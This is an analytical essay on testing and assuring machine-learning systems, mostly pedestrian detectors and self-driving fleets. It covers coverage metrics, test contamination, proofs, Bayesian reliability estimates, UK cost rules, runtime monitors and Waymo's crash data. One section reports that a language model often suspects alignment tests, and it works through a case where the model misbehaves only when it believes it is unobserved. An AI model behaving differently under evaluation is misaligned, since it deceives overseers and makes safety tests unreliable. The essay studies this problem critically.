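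Early experiments mostly confirmed the doubts. *There is Limited Correlation between Coverage and Robustness for Deep Neural Networks* (2019) states its finding in its title. *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks Through Test Case Diversity* (2021) compared the coverage of many sets of test images with the number of faults each set exposed, and concluded that coverage was "not a good indicator of fault detection". *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks* (2022) found that generating tests to raise coverage exposed fewer defects than altering images in the direction that most increases the network's error. But retraining on those altered images did not repair the defects that the coverage-driven tests had found, so the coverage-driven tests were exposing defects that the other method missed.

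Later measures are more elaborate. Neural Coverage (NLC, 2023) measures how widely neurons' outputs vary, individually and together. Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"*, show that NLC lacks properties that a measure of test progress needs. For a single neuron, NLC is the variance of its outputs. Two tests with outputs of +10 and −10 give a coverage of 100. If testers add two more, with outputs of +5 and −5, coverage falls to 62.5, although they have tested more than before.

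To keep the score from falling, NLC's designers ignored any test that would lower it, but this makes the result depend on the order of the tests. Running the ±5 tests first gives 25 and then 62.5, while running the ±10 tests first gives 100. On real networks, changing the order lowered the score by up to 10.42%. The score also has no maximum, so testers cannot tell from it when to stop. Kim and colleagues accept that it can still help guide programs that generate tests.

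They describe another measure, Input Domain Coverage, as strongly correlated with fault detection. It uses a second network, separate from the one under test, to compress pictures into a small number of learned features, and testers count how many combinations of those features their tests include. This avoids relying on a human list, but the features come from the second network's training pictures. If none of those contained a reflection, the network may have no feature for one. A low score on such a measure can show testers where to look next, but a high score is poor evidence that little remains to be found.

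### Test cases that enter the training set

When a test exposes a failure, developers often want to train the model on that case. Once they do, the case is no longer a valid test, because the model may have memorized it. Guidance from the University of York, *2.3.3 Verification of the learned model*, requires that test data not overlap with the data used for learning.

A library of edge cases makes this rule hard to keep. Suppose a company's detector fails 50 of the 500 edge cases in its library. The company trains on all 500, and the new version fails two. The failure rate on the library has dropped from 10% to 0.4%, but the rate on edge cases that nobody has collected may have dropped to 1%, or only to 9%, and the company can't tell which from the library. Developers can get a similar result without training on any of the test cases, if they write training examples that closely resemble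 them. That happened with Anthropic's imitation dilemmas, which reduced bad behaviour on the test they imitated but not in the broader audits.

Even a test set that never enters training wears out if developers use it to choose between versions. Take 20 versions of a detector, each with a true failure rate of 1%, and test them all on the same 1,000 cases. On average each fails ten times, but some are luckier than others, and the luckiest of the 20 will typically fail only about five times. The company releases that version and reports a failure rate of 0.5%, half the true figure. (This assumes that the versions fail on different cases. The effect is smaller if they mostly fail on the same ones.)

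Developers following the safety standard ISO 21448 have to argue that few unknown conditions that trigger failures remain. Burton and McDermid (2023), in *Closing the gaps*, note that the standard gives no guidance on setting a quantitative limit for how many are acceptable, and they expect that some will inevitably remain in complex systems. A library of repaired cases provides no evidence of how many remain, because every case in it is already known. That evidence has to come from new encounters, which are the basis for estimates of the missing mass.

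### Evidence about an earlier model

Retraining replaces the model that the developers tested. Even with the same data, a new copy can rely on different shortcuts, as D'Amour and colleagues found with their 50 networks. Ryan and McDermid list this among the challenges for their own proposal. If retraining substantially changes a model's actual domain, the safety measures around the model, and sometimes the design, also need updating.

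For example, a shuttle's developers know that its detector often misses people behind bicycles after dark, so they make the shuttle drive slowly at night. Retraining then fixes most of the night-time misses but causes new ones at sunset. The speed limit now protects people from a failure that rarely happens, and nothing protects them from the new failure at sunset. Every test result in the safety case is still accurate for the detector that was tested, but some of the tests were run before the retraining.

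Frequent updates also limit what a fleet's mileage can prove. If a fleet covers two million miles a week and gets a new model every four weeks, no version drives more than eight million miles. By the 3/n rule, a version would need to drive 300 million miles without a fatal crash to show that it is no worse than human drivers.

*The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) cites statistical methods that carry evidence over from one software version to the next by assuming that the change is an improvement. The methods are sound if that assumption holds, but it can be wrong. For example, one Waymo release made its cars pull away from stopped school buses, though Waymo presumably expected the release to be an improvement.

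Evidence can also stop being valid without any change to the model. Burton and McDermid use the term *assurance uncertainty* for doubts about whether a safety argument is complete and valid, including whether it will stay valid as the surroundings and society's view of tolerable risk change.

### Proofs with narrow conditions

A mathematical proof seems immune to all this, since it covers every input in a range and not just a sample. But the range has to be one that somebody can write down. Most attempts at proving things about image classifiers concern *pointwise robustness*. The verifier takes one picture x₀ and tries to prove that the network gives the same answer for every picture x with

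|x − x₀| ≤ ε

where ε is the largest permitted change to any pixel. A thousand such proofs cover a thousand small neighbourhoods. When a cloud passes over the same street, most of the pixels change by more than a small ε, so tomorrow's picture will probably lie in none of them. Khlaaf and Ryan call the choice of neighbourhood arbitrary and doubt that anyone can say what safety claim such a proof would support, because nobody can predict all the pictures the system will receive. The proof also concerns only whether the answer changes. A network could be provably robust around the photograph of the mural and call every picture in the neighbourhood a bus.

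Proofs about simple inputs are more useful. For example, a proof might show that a small network brakes correctly for any measured distance between 5 and 200 metres. But it doesn't show that the measurement is accurate. If the camera misses a pedestrian, the network receives a clear road as its input and does not brake, which is consistent with the proof.

The proof also assumes that the computer does the calculation the verifier modelled. Verifiers often treat a network as if it worked with exact numbers, but chips round each result. In double-precision arithmetic, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 and 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) differ in the sixteenth decimal place, and different chips may add the same numbers in different orders. In *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (2020), Kai Jia and Martin Rinard used such rounding errors to find pictures that a verifier had certified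 as safe but the running network got wrong. These pictures sit almost exactly on the boundary between two answers, so a car would rarely meet one by accident. A verifier can avoid the problem by allowing for the largest possible rounding error in its bounds.

Faults in the surrounding software are a more ordinary danger. Khlaaf and Ryan ran a commercial code checker on the C and C++ code of YOLO, the family of detectors to which YOLOv5 belongs. The possible errors it found included many places where the program released memory without checking that this was safe, which could lead it to load wrong but plausible weights. In a webcam demonstration, two parts of the program could use the same stored image at once, which could corrupt the image and make the detector miss an object. Khlaaf and Ryan did not show that either fault had caused a failure. But if a vehicle loads weights that differ from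 those in the developers' files, a proof about the network in those files does not apply to the network the vehicle is running.

### Models that recognise a test

Language models, unlike pedestrian detectors, can sometimes distinguish a test from real use. In 96% of cases in tests covered by the UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation.

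A model's suspicion that it is being tested spoils the test only if it changes how the model behaves. Anthropic's own audits of Mythos 5.2 suggest that it often does. Cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, reports that in 43% of the audit transcripts, an AI judge linked internal signs of test awareness to a substantive choice the model made, compared with 32% to 36% for three other recent models. Cheema criticises Anthropic for giving little or no estimate of how the awareness changed behaviour, or in which direction.

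If a model never misbehaves when it suspects a test, misbehaves in 1% of other cases, and suspects 96% of tests, the tests will show a misbehavior rate of 0.04%. If it never suspects a test in real use, its rate there will be 1%, or 25 times as high. These figures assume the worst about the model's motives, and a model that also suspects tests during real work would behave better there. Still, more tests of the same kind would not reveal the difference between the two rates.

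### Secret tests

A company can keep its tests from becoming training material by giving a separate team a set of cases that the developers never see. The set still gradually becomes a less reliable test, because every reported score helps the developers choose between versions. The team can slow this by reporting only a pass or a fail and by regularly replacing the cases.

Secret test scenes will also leave out the shopfronts if the team stages them from the same incomplete list of attributes as everyone else. Cases drawn at random from service would include shopfronts and, if the system is a language model, should also be harder for it to recognise as tests. However, random cases include few of the rare situations that cause much of the harm, so the team also needs staged cases and has to report the two sets of results separately.

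### Conservative Bayesian inference

*Conservative Bayesian inference* is a more formal way to prevent overconfidence. In ordinary Bayesian inference, an assessor starts with a *prior*, a set of probabilities for the possible failure rates, and updates it with test results. Choosing a full prior is difficult, and an optimistic one leads to optimistic conclusions. The conservative method needs only a partial statement, such as "I am 80% confident that the failure rate is below one in 1,000". As *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) explains, the method uses whichever prior consistent with that statement leads to the most pessimistic conclusion.

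A shuttle's assessor might be 90% confident, before any testing, that the detector meets its design target of one failure in 10,000. The company wants to claim that the rate is below one in 1,000. The most pessimistic prior puts all of the 90% on exactly one in 10,000, the worst rate that meets the target. It puts the other 10% just above one in 1,000, because among the rates that would make the claim false, this one best explains a run without failures. After n tests with no failure, the confidence in the claim is at least

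a(1 − t)ⁿ / [ a(1 − t)ⁿ + (1 − a)(1 − b)ⁿ ]

where a is 0.9, t is the target rate and b is the claimed limit. It reaches 95% after about 830 tests. An assessor who began with only 50% confidence would need about 3,270, slightly more than the 3,000 that the 3/n rule requires. The method is therefore pessimistic about everything except the starting figure. If the 90% came from a coverage score on an incomplete list, the false confidence is already in the calculation.

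Salako and Muhammad found another way a cautious calculation can go wrong. They consider a monitor that checks a self-driving car's plans and either allows them or intervenes. It can fail by intervening without need or by missing a danger, but many logs record only that a failure happened, not which kind. This missing detail matters greatly after even one failure, though it makes no difference if there have been none.

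In one of Salako and Muhammad's examples, the monitor makes about 900 billion correct decisions and then one mistake. An assessor who ignores the type of failure needs about ten billion more correct decisions to regain 95% confidence, while one who accounts for it needs about ten trillion. With weaker prior knowledge, no number is enough. The assessor's original confidence was compatible with a good monitor that never makes that kind of mistake, so the mistake is strong evidence that the monitor is a bad one. These numbers come from illustrative targets, not from a real car. When the failure types are unknown, Salako and Muhammad recommend calculating the result for every possible combination of types and using the lowest result.

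They also considered cases where successive decisions are not independent, as when a car spends all morning on the same sunny road. Confidence under the most pessimistic prior at first rises with the number of correct decisions, but eventually falls towards zero. A very long run without failures can be what one would expect from an unreliable monitor on an easy stretch of driving. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) raises a similar doubt about successive miles driven by an automated car. A company can reduce the problem by testing in many places and kinds of weather, but a simple count of miles does not measure that variety.

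### Doubts written into the safety case

No statistical method can quantify a condition that nobody has thought of. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) argue in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* that testing alone is not enough when people need very high confidence, and that engineers must also thoroughly understand how the system works internally. This requirement is similar to Ryan and McDermid's wish to interrogate the model, and it faces the same difficulty because nobody yet understands a large network that well.

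Engineers can write down the reasons why a safety argument might fail. Salako and Muhammad summarise an approach called Assurance 2.0, in which safety arguments should deal explicitly with these reasons, called *defeaters*. For the shuttle, one defeater would be "the test scenes come from a list that nobody has compared with random recordings from service". The developers would then have to make the comparison or explain why the claim holds without it. A defeater is useful only if it is specific enough to act on, unlike "there may be unknown conditions", which is true of every system.

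Written doubts change most of the claims in this section quite a lot, as some invented examples show.

| Claim | The same claim with its conditions |
|---|---|
| The detector fails in 0.1% of cases | It fails in 0.1% of scenes staged from a list of 15 attributes |
| It passes 498 of 500 edge cases | It passes them after training on all 500 |
| The fleet has driven 200 million miles without a fatal crash | It has driven eight million of them with the current software |
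| The network is provably robust | Its answer stays the same for tiny changes to 1,000 chosen pictures, if the arithmetic is exact |

### Whether the remedies are to blame

Each claim on the left encourages false confidence because it omits the conditions included in the accurate version on the right. To that extent, the fault lies in the reporting. A company can tighten a specification or train on edge cases and still report the conditions, and a company that used none of the remedies could still report misleading coverage figures.

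The remedies make accurate reporting harder. Once a system has been trained on a failed case, that case no longer provides independent evidence, and retraining makes earlier test results less relevant. Developers therefore often know less about a system after improving it. New tests can replace the lost evidence, but they cost money, and developers can still quote the old results. Repairs also remove only the failures people know about, which is why the estimate for the hypothetical shuttle went from 1.4 to 3.5 times too low, although nobody misreported anything.

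It is hard to establish whether real developers become overconfident in this way, because that would take a record of what they believed at the time. Waymo had validated its school-bus repair and told the Austin school district that its fixes were sufficient, but its cars kept passing school buses. This single case, from a company that publishes more than most, supports Ryan and McDermid's claim that false confidence "may" follow, but not their claim that it "will". Burton and McDermid recommend monitoring how systems perform in service and comparing this with what their developers predicted. If companies published a predicted failure rate with each release, outsiders could check whether the predictions become more optimistic with each round of repair.

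## When another round of repair is worth its cost

Ryan and McDermid write that the cost and effort of the three remedies "may not be proportional to the benefits", but they give no figures. Whether they are right about a particular repair depends on how much harm it prevents, what it costs, and what else the same money could buy. As before, a repair lowers the yearly risk by g · r − n, the part of the failure type's risk that it removes minus any new risk. If the repair stays useful for T years, its value for money is

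(g · r − n) · T / cost

The cost includes finding the cause, collecting data, retraining the model and testing the new version.

### The British rule on when to stop

A developer with a fixed budget would start with the measure that has the highest ratio of benefit to cost and stop when the money ran out. British employers must keep reducing a risk, even beyond their budget, until the cost of doing more is grossly disproportionate to the benefit.

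The rule goes back to *Edwards v National Coal Board*, which the Court of Appeal decided in 1949. The judges considered whether it had been reasonably practicable to secure the roof and sides of a road in a mine. Lord Justice Asquith held that the owner must weigh the risk against the money, time or trouble needed to avert it, and is excused only by showing "a gross disproportion between them". Lord Justice Tucker added that the greater the risk, the less weight cost should have. In a longer extract that Bampton (2025) quotes in a talk, Asquith also required the owner to do this calculation before the accident.

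The Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974 made "reasonably practicable" a central part of employers' duties. The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which enforces the Act, still relies on *Edwards* to interpret the phrase, although SHP's *Legislation and proportionality reckoning with risk* points out that the case was a personal-injury claim and predates the Act. HSE's *ALARP "at a glance"* contrasts the "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP) test with ordinary cost-benefit analysis. Normally a company adopts a measure if the benefits exceed the costs, but under ALARP it must adopt the measure unless the costs exceed the benefits by a gross margin.

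HSE has no formula for "gross" disproportion, but it lists some rules of thumb that date from a 1987 public inquiry into the Sizewell B nuclear power station. Costs could be up to three times the benefits for risks to workers, twice for low risks to the public, and ten times for high risks to the public. HSE's *Cost Benefit Analysis (CBA) checklist* applies a factor of ten to a chemical plant where an explosion would kill 20 people and injure 340. The chance of an explosion is 1 in 100,000 a year, and the plant will run for 25 years. At HSE's 2003 values for deaths and injuries, eliminating the risk is worth £9,283, so the company might reasonably have to spend up to about £93,000.

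This rule is stricter than Ryan and McDermid's wording in two ways. A company can refuse a repair only if its cost is grossly disproportionate to the benefit, and it can't refuse one because a monitor would improve safety more per pound spent. When several options pass the test, HSE expects the company to choose the option or combination that leaves the least risk. A company isn't exempt because it can't afford a measure.

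The British government's consultation *Automated vehicles* (2026) proposes a different standard for self-driving cars, which is that they should be as safe as careful and competent human drivers. The consultation ran until 9 September, and the final principles are due before Parliament in 2027, according to the insurance brokers' association BIBA (2026). The gross-disproportion test is more useful for deciding whether another repair is worth making, because it applies to each further measure however safe the system already is, while the proposed standard sets a level for the cars to reach.

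### One repair or a general safeguard

Koopman's imaginary fleet meets one surprise per million miles. Suppose it drives 100 million miles a year and the average surprise causes £50,000 of harm, or £5 million a year in total. One repair costs £750,000, removes a whole failure type, introduces no new failures and stays useful for five years. A general safeguard, which doesn't depend on knowing the failure types, costs £5 million and catches half of all surprises.

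| Measure | Surprises removed | Harm prevented in five years | Cost divided by benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repair one of 100 equally common types | 1% | £250,000 | 3 |
| Repair one of 100,000 equally common types | 0.001% | £250 | 3,000 |
| General safeguard, in either case | 50% | £12.5 million | 0.4 |

With 100 types, an ordinary cost-benefit analysis would reject the repair, because it costs three times what it saves. HSE's factor of ten for high risks to the public would require it, and would still do so with up to about 333 types. With 100,000 types, no plausible factor would require the repair. Developers can roughly judge which case they are in from the share of surprises in their log whose type appears only once.

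The safeguard looks far better than either repair in the table, which leaves out most of the safeguard's problems. Suppose it reacts too late in a fifth of the cases it catches, so that it prevents 40% of the harm, or £10 million over five years. Running it costs £1 million a year. Suppose also that it raises a false alarm every 10,000 miles, and each needless stop loses £50 of business. That adds another £2.5 million over five years. If one needless stop in 1,000 leads to a collision that does £20,000 of harm, the false alarms also cause £1 million of harm. HSE would subtract this from the benefit, because the measure moves some of the same hazard onto other people. The final cost is £12.5 million for a benefit of £9 million, a ratio of 1.4.

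The safeguard still passes the British test at a factor of two. But if it raised a false alarm every 1,000 miles, the collisions from needless stops would cancel out its benefit.

Large fleets have more reason than small ones to keep repairing the model. If the fleet drove ten times as far, a repair would prevent ten times as much harm for roughly the same price, and it would pass at a factor of ten with up to about 3,300 types. The safeguard's false alarms, and any staff it needs, would grow with the mileage.

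Repairs and the safeguard also affect each other's value. Once the safeguard prevents 40% of the harm from every type, a repair in the case with 100 types saves only £150,000, and its ratio of cost to savings rises from 3 to 5. Repairing failures that the safeguard never catches keeps its full value, so developers should repair those first.

All these inputs are uncertain. HSE warns that some estimates may be wrong by a factor of three or more, and that a company has not made a compelling case against a measure if the ratio exceeds the limit by less than threefold. If the limit is ten, a ratio of 20 would not justify refusing the repair.

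### Interrogating the model

Ryan and McDermid prefer instead to probe the trained model and write a second description of the domain from the results. For each gap, safety engineers first look for protection elsewhere in the system, such as a lower speed or another sensor. They reserve retraining for severe gaps that nothing else handles better.

In 2024, the two authors named several obstacles. Someone has to translate the model's internal numbers into conditions that a safety engineer can use. Engineers must also decide how long the model may be outside its domain, since losing sight of a pedestrian for a single video frame may be harmless. Retraining can move the boundaries, so the interrogation has to be quick enough to repeat. Researchers have since made progress on parts of this.

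When a neural network has few enough inputs, developers can test every combination of their values. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) proposes this for certifying neural networks in aviation. Developers divide each input into steps and compare the network's answer with the correct one at every combination. Two inputs with 1,000 steps each have a million combinations, which a computer can check in moments. A grey picture of only 100 by 100 pixels has 256¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ possible versions, a number with more than 24,000 digits, which is far too many to test.

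For images, developers can instead search the test results for a model's weak spots. *Detecting Systematic Weaknesses in Vision Models along Predefined Human-Understandable Dimensions* (Gannamaneni, Rao and colleagues, 2025) used CLIP, a model that matches pictures with text, to label test pictures by attributes people had chosen, which for pedestrians could include clothing colour or how much of the person is hidden. A second program then searched for combinations of attributes on which the tested model made unusually many errors.

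CLIP's labels are sometimes wrong, which makes weak spots look milder than they are. Suppose 80% of the people it labels "hidden" really are hidden, and 90% of those it labels "visible" really are visible. The detector misses 25% of the first group and 7.5% of the second. The true miss rate for hidden people is then

(0.9 · 25% − 0.2 · 7.5%) / (0.8 + 0.9 − 1) = 30%

This correction assumes that CLIP's mistakes are unrelated to the detector's. Gannamaneni and colleagues found that this is not always true, which makes sense because both could easily get a dark, blurry figure wrong.

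The search covers only human attributes, so that developers will know which pictures to collect for retraining. The method can therefore find weaknesses that people can name but have not noticed. It will not find a weakness to low sun reflected in shopfronts, for example, unless somebody has added that to the list of attributes.

In *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis*, Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance (2025) used a program to learn new domain limits for an automated parking system from simulated runs. Under one learned rule, when the sun is low, the domain includes vehicle lighting only up to about 60 lux. Few engineers would have written such a limit, so this is the kind of result Ryan and McDermid hope for. But the published rules contradict each other. At 60 km/h in dry weather with a higher sun, one rule puts the car inside the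 domain and another outside it.

*From Failure to Alignment* (2026) describes a cycle much like the one Ryan and McDermid propose. A program searches the permitted conditions for cases where the system breaks its requirements. Developers then change the data, the model, the rest of the system, the requirements or the stated domain, and repeat the search.

All these methods judge a model only by its outputs. Valentin, Bruvik and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System*, examined how a model works internally. Their network finds the corners of a runway in a picture taken during the approach, and a computer uses them to work out the aircraft's position. The runway may be less than ten pixels wide, and an error of more than two pixels can put the estimated position off by hundreds of metres.

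The network turns each small patch of the picture into a list of 384 numbers. Valentin and colleagues broke these lists down into combinations of 512 recurring patterns. They classed a pattern as content, such as a runway edge, if it behaved the same way in pictures from two simulators and two satellite sources, and as style, such as haze or colour, if it varied between the four. The network's final step relied almost entirely on content, which is some evidence that it had not learned a shortcut based on the look of one source. But a shortcut that works in all four sources would also be classed as content.

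Their result is narrower than a full account of the network, which they consider out of reach for now, but developers can use it immediately in a runtime monitor.

### Runtime monitors

The monitor that Valentin and colleagues built checks how many of the patterns the network needs are found in the current picture, and the system discards the network's answer if there are too few. This could catch domain gaps that checks of altitude or weather would miss. Given one picture it should reject and one it should accept, the monitor ranks them correctly 96% of the time, using only 34 of the 512 patterns. The test used an artificial dataset, so the false-alarm rate on real approaches is unknown.

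The German Aerospace Center has tested simpler monitors in flight. *Runtime monitoring of operational design domain to safeguard machine learning components* (Torens, Jünger and colleagues, 2025) describes twelve flights of a drone whose person detector had the altitude, speed and tilt limits described earlier. A monitor checked the drone's position and whether it stayed within those limits, and mannequins stood in for people. The researchers deliberately broke the limits on some flights, for example by flying at 80 metres when the detector's specification ended at 50. They labelled 587 of the 6,993 pictures by hand to measure the detector's performance.

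| | All pictures | Pictures inside the specified domain |
|---|---|---|
| Detections that were correct | 74% | 96% |
| Mannequins found | 51% | 87% |

Discarding the pictures from outside the domain cut the share of missed mannequins from 49% to 13%. The size of this gain depends on the flight plan, because a drone that seldom leaves the domain takes few such pictures.

The remaining 13% are the domain gap. Those pictures were within every limit, so the monitor did not flag them. Some of these misses may be less serious than they sound, because a detection counted only if its box matched the mannequin's outline closely enough. A hovering drone can also take many pictures before it lands, but a person who blends into the background in one will probably do so in the next. The chance of missing a person in three pictures is therefore probably higher than the 0.2% it would be if each picture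 had an independent 13% chance of a miss.

A second monitor checked the pictures, including their brightness, which the detector's written limits had left out. On one flight the researchers put three layers of clear tape over the lens to imitate a fault. Brightness, saturation and contrast hardly changed, but the pictures had far fewer sharp edges. The highest edge score with the tape was 0.01 and the lowest on the flights within the domain was 0.1, so a threshold between them would have separated the two groups.

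For natural changes, which are seldom as clear-cut as three layers of tape, the researchers measure how far a picture is from the training pictures and reject it beyond a cutoff. As with the false alarms in the worked example, there is a trade-off: a strict cutoff makes the accepted detections more reliable but leaves the aircraft without a detector more often. The team had not yet connected the monitors to the autopilot, so the flights don't show how many dangerous landings the monitors would prevent or how many safe ones they would interrupt.

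There also has to be a response to the monitor's alarm. In the German design, a pilot takes over. A driverless taxi can stop, but then someone has to work out how it should continue.

### Remote assistance

In *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety* (2026), Koopman argues that the industry already relies on remote workers to cope with the heavy tail. He writes that developers need to train for only enough edge cases that people will accept the remaining risk. He estimates that reaching that point through training alone would easily take another decade, if it is possible at all. Humans, by contrast, can often handle a situation they have never seen, or at least notice that something is wrong and slow down.

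Koopman sets four conditions for remote assistance to work:

1. The car must know when to ask for help.
2. The worker must understand the situation, including what happened before the request.
3. The worker must have enough time and control over the car to resolve it.
4. Workers' mistakes must be rare, because the car usually can't detect them.

The conditions multiply. Suppose a car asks for help in 80% of the situations where it needs to, the worker understands 95% of those, has the time and control to deal with 90% of the remainder, and makes the right decision in 97% of what is left. Remote assistance then resolves

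0.80 · 0.95 · 0.90 · 0.97 ≈ 66%

of the situations. Perfect workers with perfect controls would raise this only to 80%, because they never hear about the other 20%.

Koopman calls the first condition a huge technical challenge, since trained models tend to be overconfident in unfamiliar situations. Remote help therefore depends, like a runtime monitor, on recognizing those situations. A car that mistakes a mural for a bus with high confidence will not ask for help. Even when a car does ask, the remote worker can be wrong, as one was about a school bus in Austin on 12 January.

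He goes too far when he writes that every incident in the news is a failure of one of these four conditions. Any mistake a car makes without calling someone is, in a sense, a failure to ask for help, so the first condition covers almost everything and is little use in deciding what to fix. Waymo traced its original school-bus fault to the priority of two driving rules, and correcting that priority was a more direct remedy than teaching the car to call someone whenever it waited behind a bus.

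The cost of remote assistance depends on how often cars need it. If each of 1,000 cars asks for help once every ten hours and each request takes two minutes, between three and four workers are busy on average. But if a power cut turns off the traffic lights and 300 cars call within ten minutes, the company needs 60 workers at once. Koopman urges companies to plan for such surges. The extra staff would be idle most of the time, but without them the third condition fails for most of the fleet when the streets are most confusing.

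### The gap does not have to close

A system can be much safer than the alternative while its domain still has gaps, and this is the best reply to pessimism about the remedies. Waymo has the strongest evidence for it. Its cars drove 271.3 million miles without a human driver up to June 2026, and Waymo compares their crashes with the number expected of human drivers over the same distance. The counts below are calculated from Waymo's percentages.

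| Outcome | Expected with human drivers | Waymo | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% |
| Any reported injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% |

Waymo counts crashes regardless of who was at fault, using the reports it must file with NHTSA. For the human figures, its researchers use police-reported crashes and mileage from the same areas, excluding freeways and giving more weight to the parts of each city where Waymo drives most. They adjust for the estimated 32% of injury crashes that are never reported to the police, but make no such adjustment for serious crashes, which if anything makes human drivers look safer than they are. The methods have appeared in peer-reviewed journals. Carol Flannagan, a research professor at the University of Michigan's transportation institute, said in a statement published by Waymo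 (2026) that the company now drives enough miles for direct comparisons.

Three crashes is a small number, and a fleet with a true average of anywhere from 0.6 to 8.8 could have had three by chance. But even 8.8 is only 15% of the expected 58, so chance can't explain the difference. Waymo marks a crash's severity as "unknown" if it can't get the police report in time, so a few cases may be missing, but a few would not reverse the difference.

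Analysts have other reservations, which Quartz summarises from a Los Angeles Times report. The cars drive only on city roads that Waymo has already mapped, and most of the data comes from Waymo or its partners. Outsiders can check some of the data, because Waymo publishes the list of crashes and the mileage behind its figures.

The human comparison also includes drunk and distracted drivers and old cars. In a separate study of insurance claims over 25 million miles, by Waymo and the reinsurer Swiss Re, Waymo's cars had 90% fewer injury claims than recent-model cars with human drivers. This comparison addresses the effect of old cars but still includes drunk and distracted drivers. Nobody knows how many miles sober, attentive people drive, so nobody can calculate their crash rate in the same way. To match Waymo's rate of serious crashes, they would need a rate about a twentieth of the human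 average.

The comparison leaves out some harms. Waymo does not report deaths separately because it has not driven far enough to draw conclusions about them. The comparison excludes freeways, so it misses Waymo's troubles in freeway construction zones. It also does not count passing a stopped school bus unless someone gets hurt. The record therefore supports a claim about injuries on the streets where Waymo has driven, but the cars can still have a serious domain gap that has not yet injured anyone.

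It also can't show which remedy was responsible. Waymo's cars avoid some roads and pause in storms. They have detailed maps, several kinds of sensor and a separate program that checks every planned path. Remote workers help in ambiguous situations, which Waymo says is part of why it could expand safely. Waymo also made repairs and retrained its software throughout, and it pools the results from all versions. The pooled rate would look the same whether remote workers handled the hard cases or retraining removed them.

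A falling crash rate over successive versions would be better evidence for repair. The British consultation cites an 85% reduction in serious-injury crashes over Waymo's first 56.7 million miles, and the figure is now 95%. This difference could easily be due to chance. At the human rate of about 0.2 serious-injury crashes per million miles, an 85% reduction over that distance leaves only about two crashes, which would put two of the three crashes in the first fifth of the mileage. Waymo could test for improvement by reporting airbag and injury crashes, which are more frequent, separately for each major software version.

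### The missing prices

Waymo's safety data, Koopman's essay and the German flight tests contain no costs, so the prices in the worked example are guesses, and real ones could change the ranking of the measures. To judge whether another round of repair was worth its cost, an outsider would need to know what the company spent on it, including the new tests, and how far the failure rate fell on fresh cases. For remote assistance, the most useful figures would be requests per thousand miles, the share that workers resolve correctly and cars per worker. An operator has to collect most of these anyway to decide how many people to hire.
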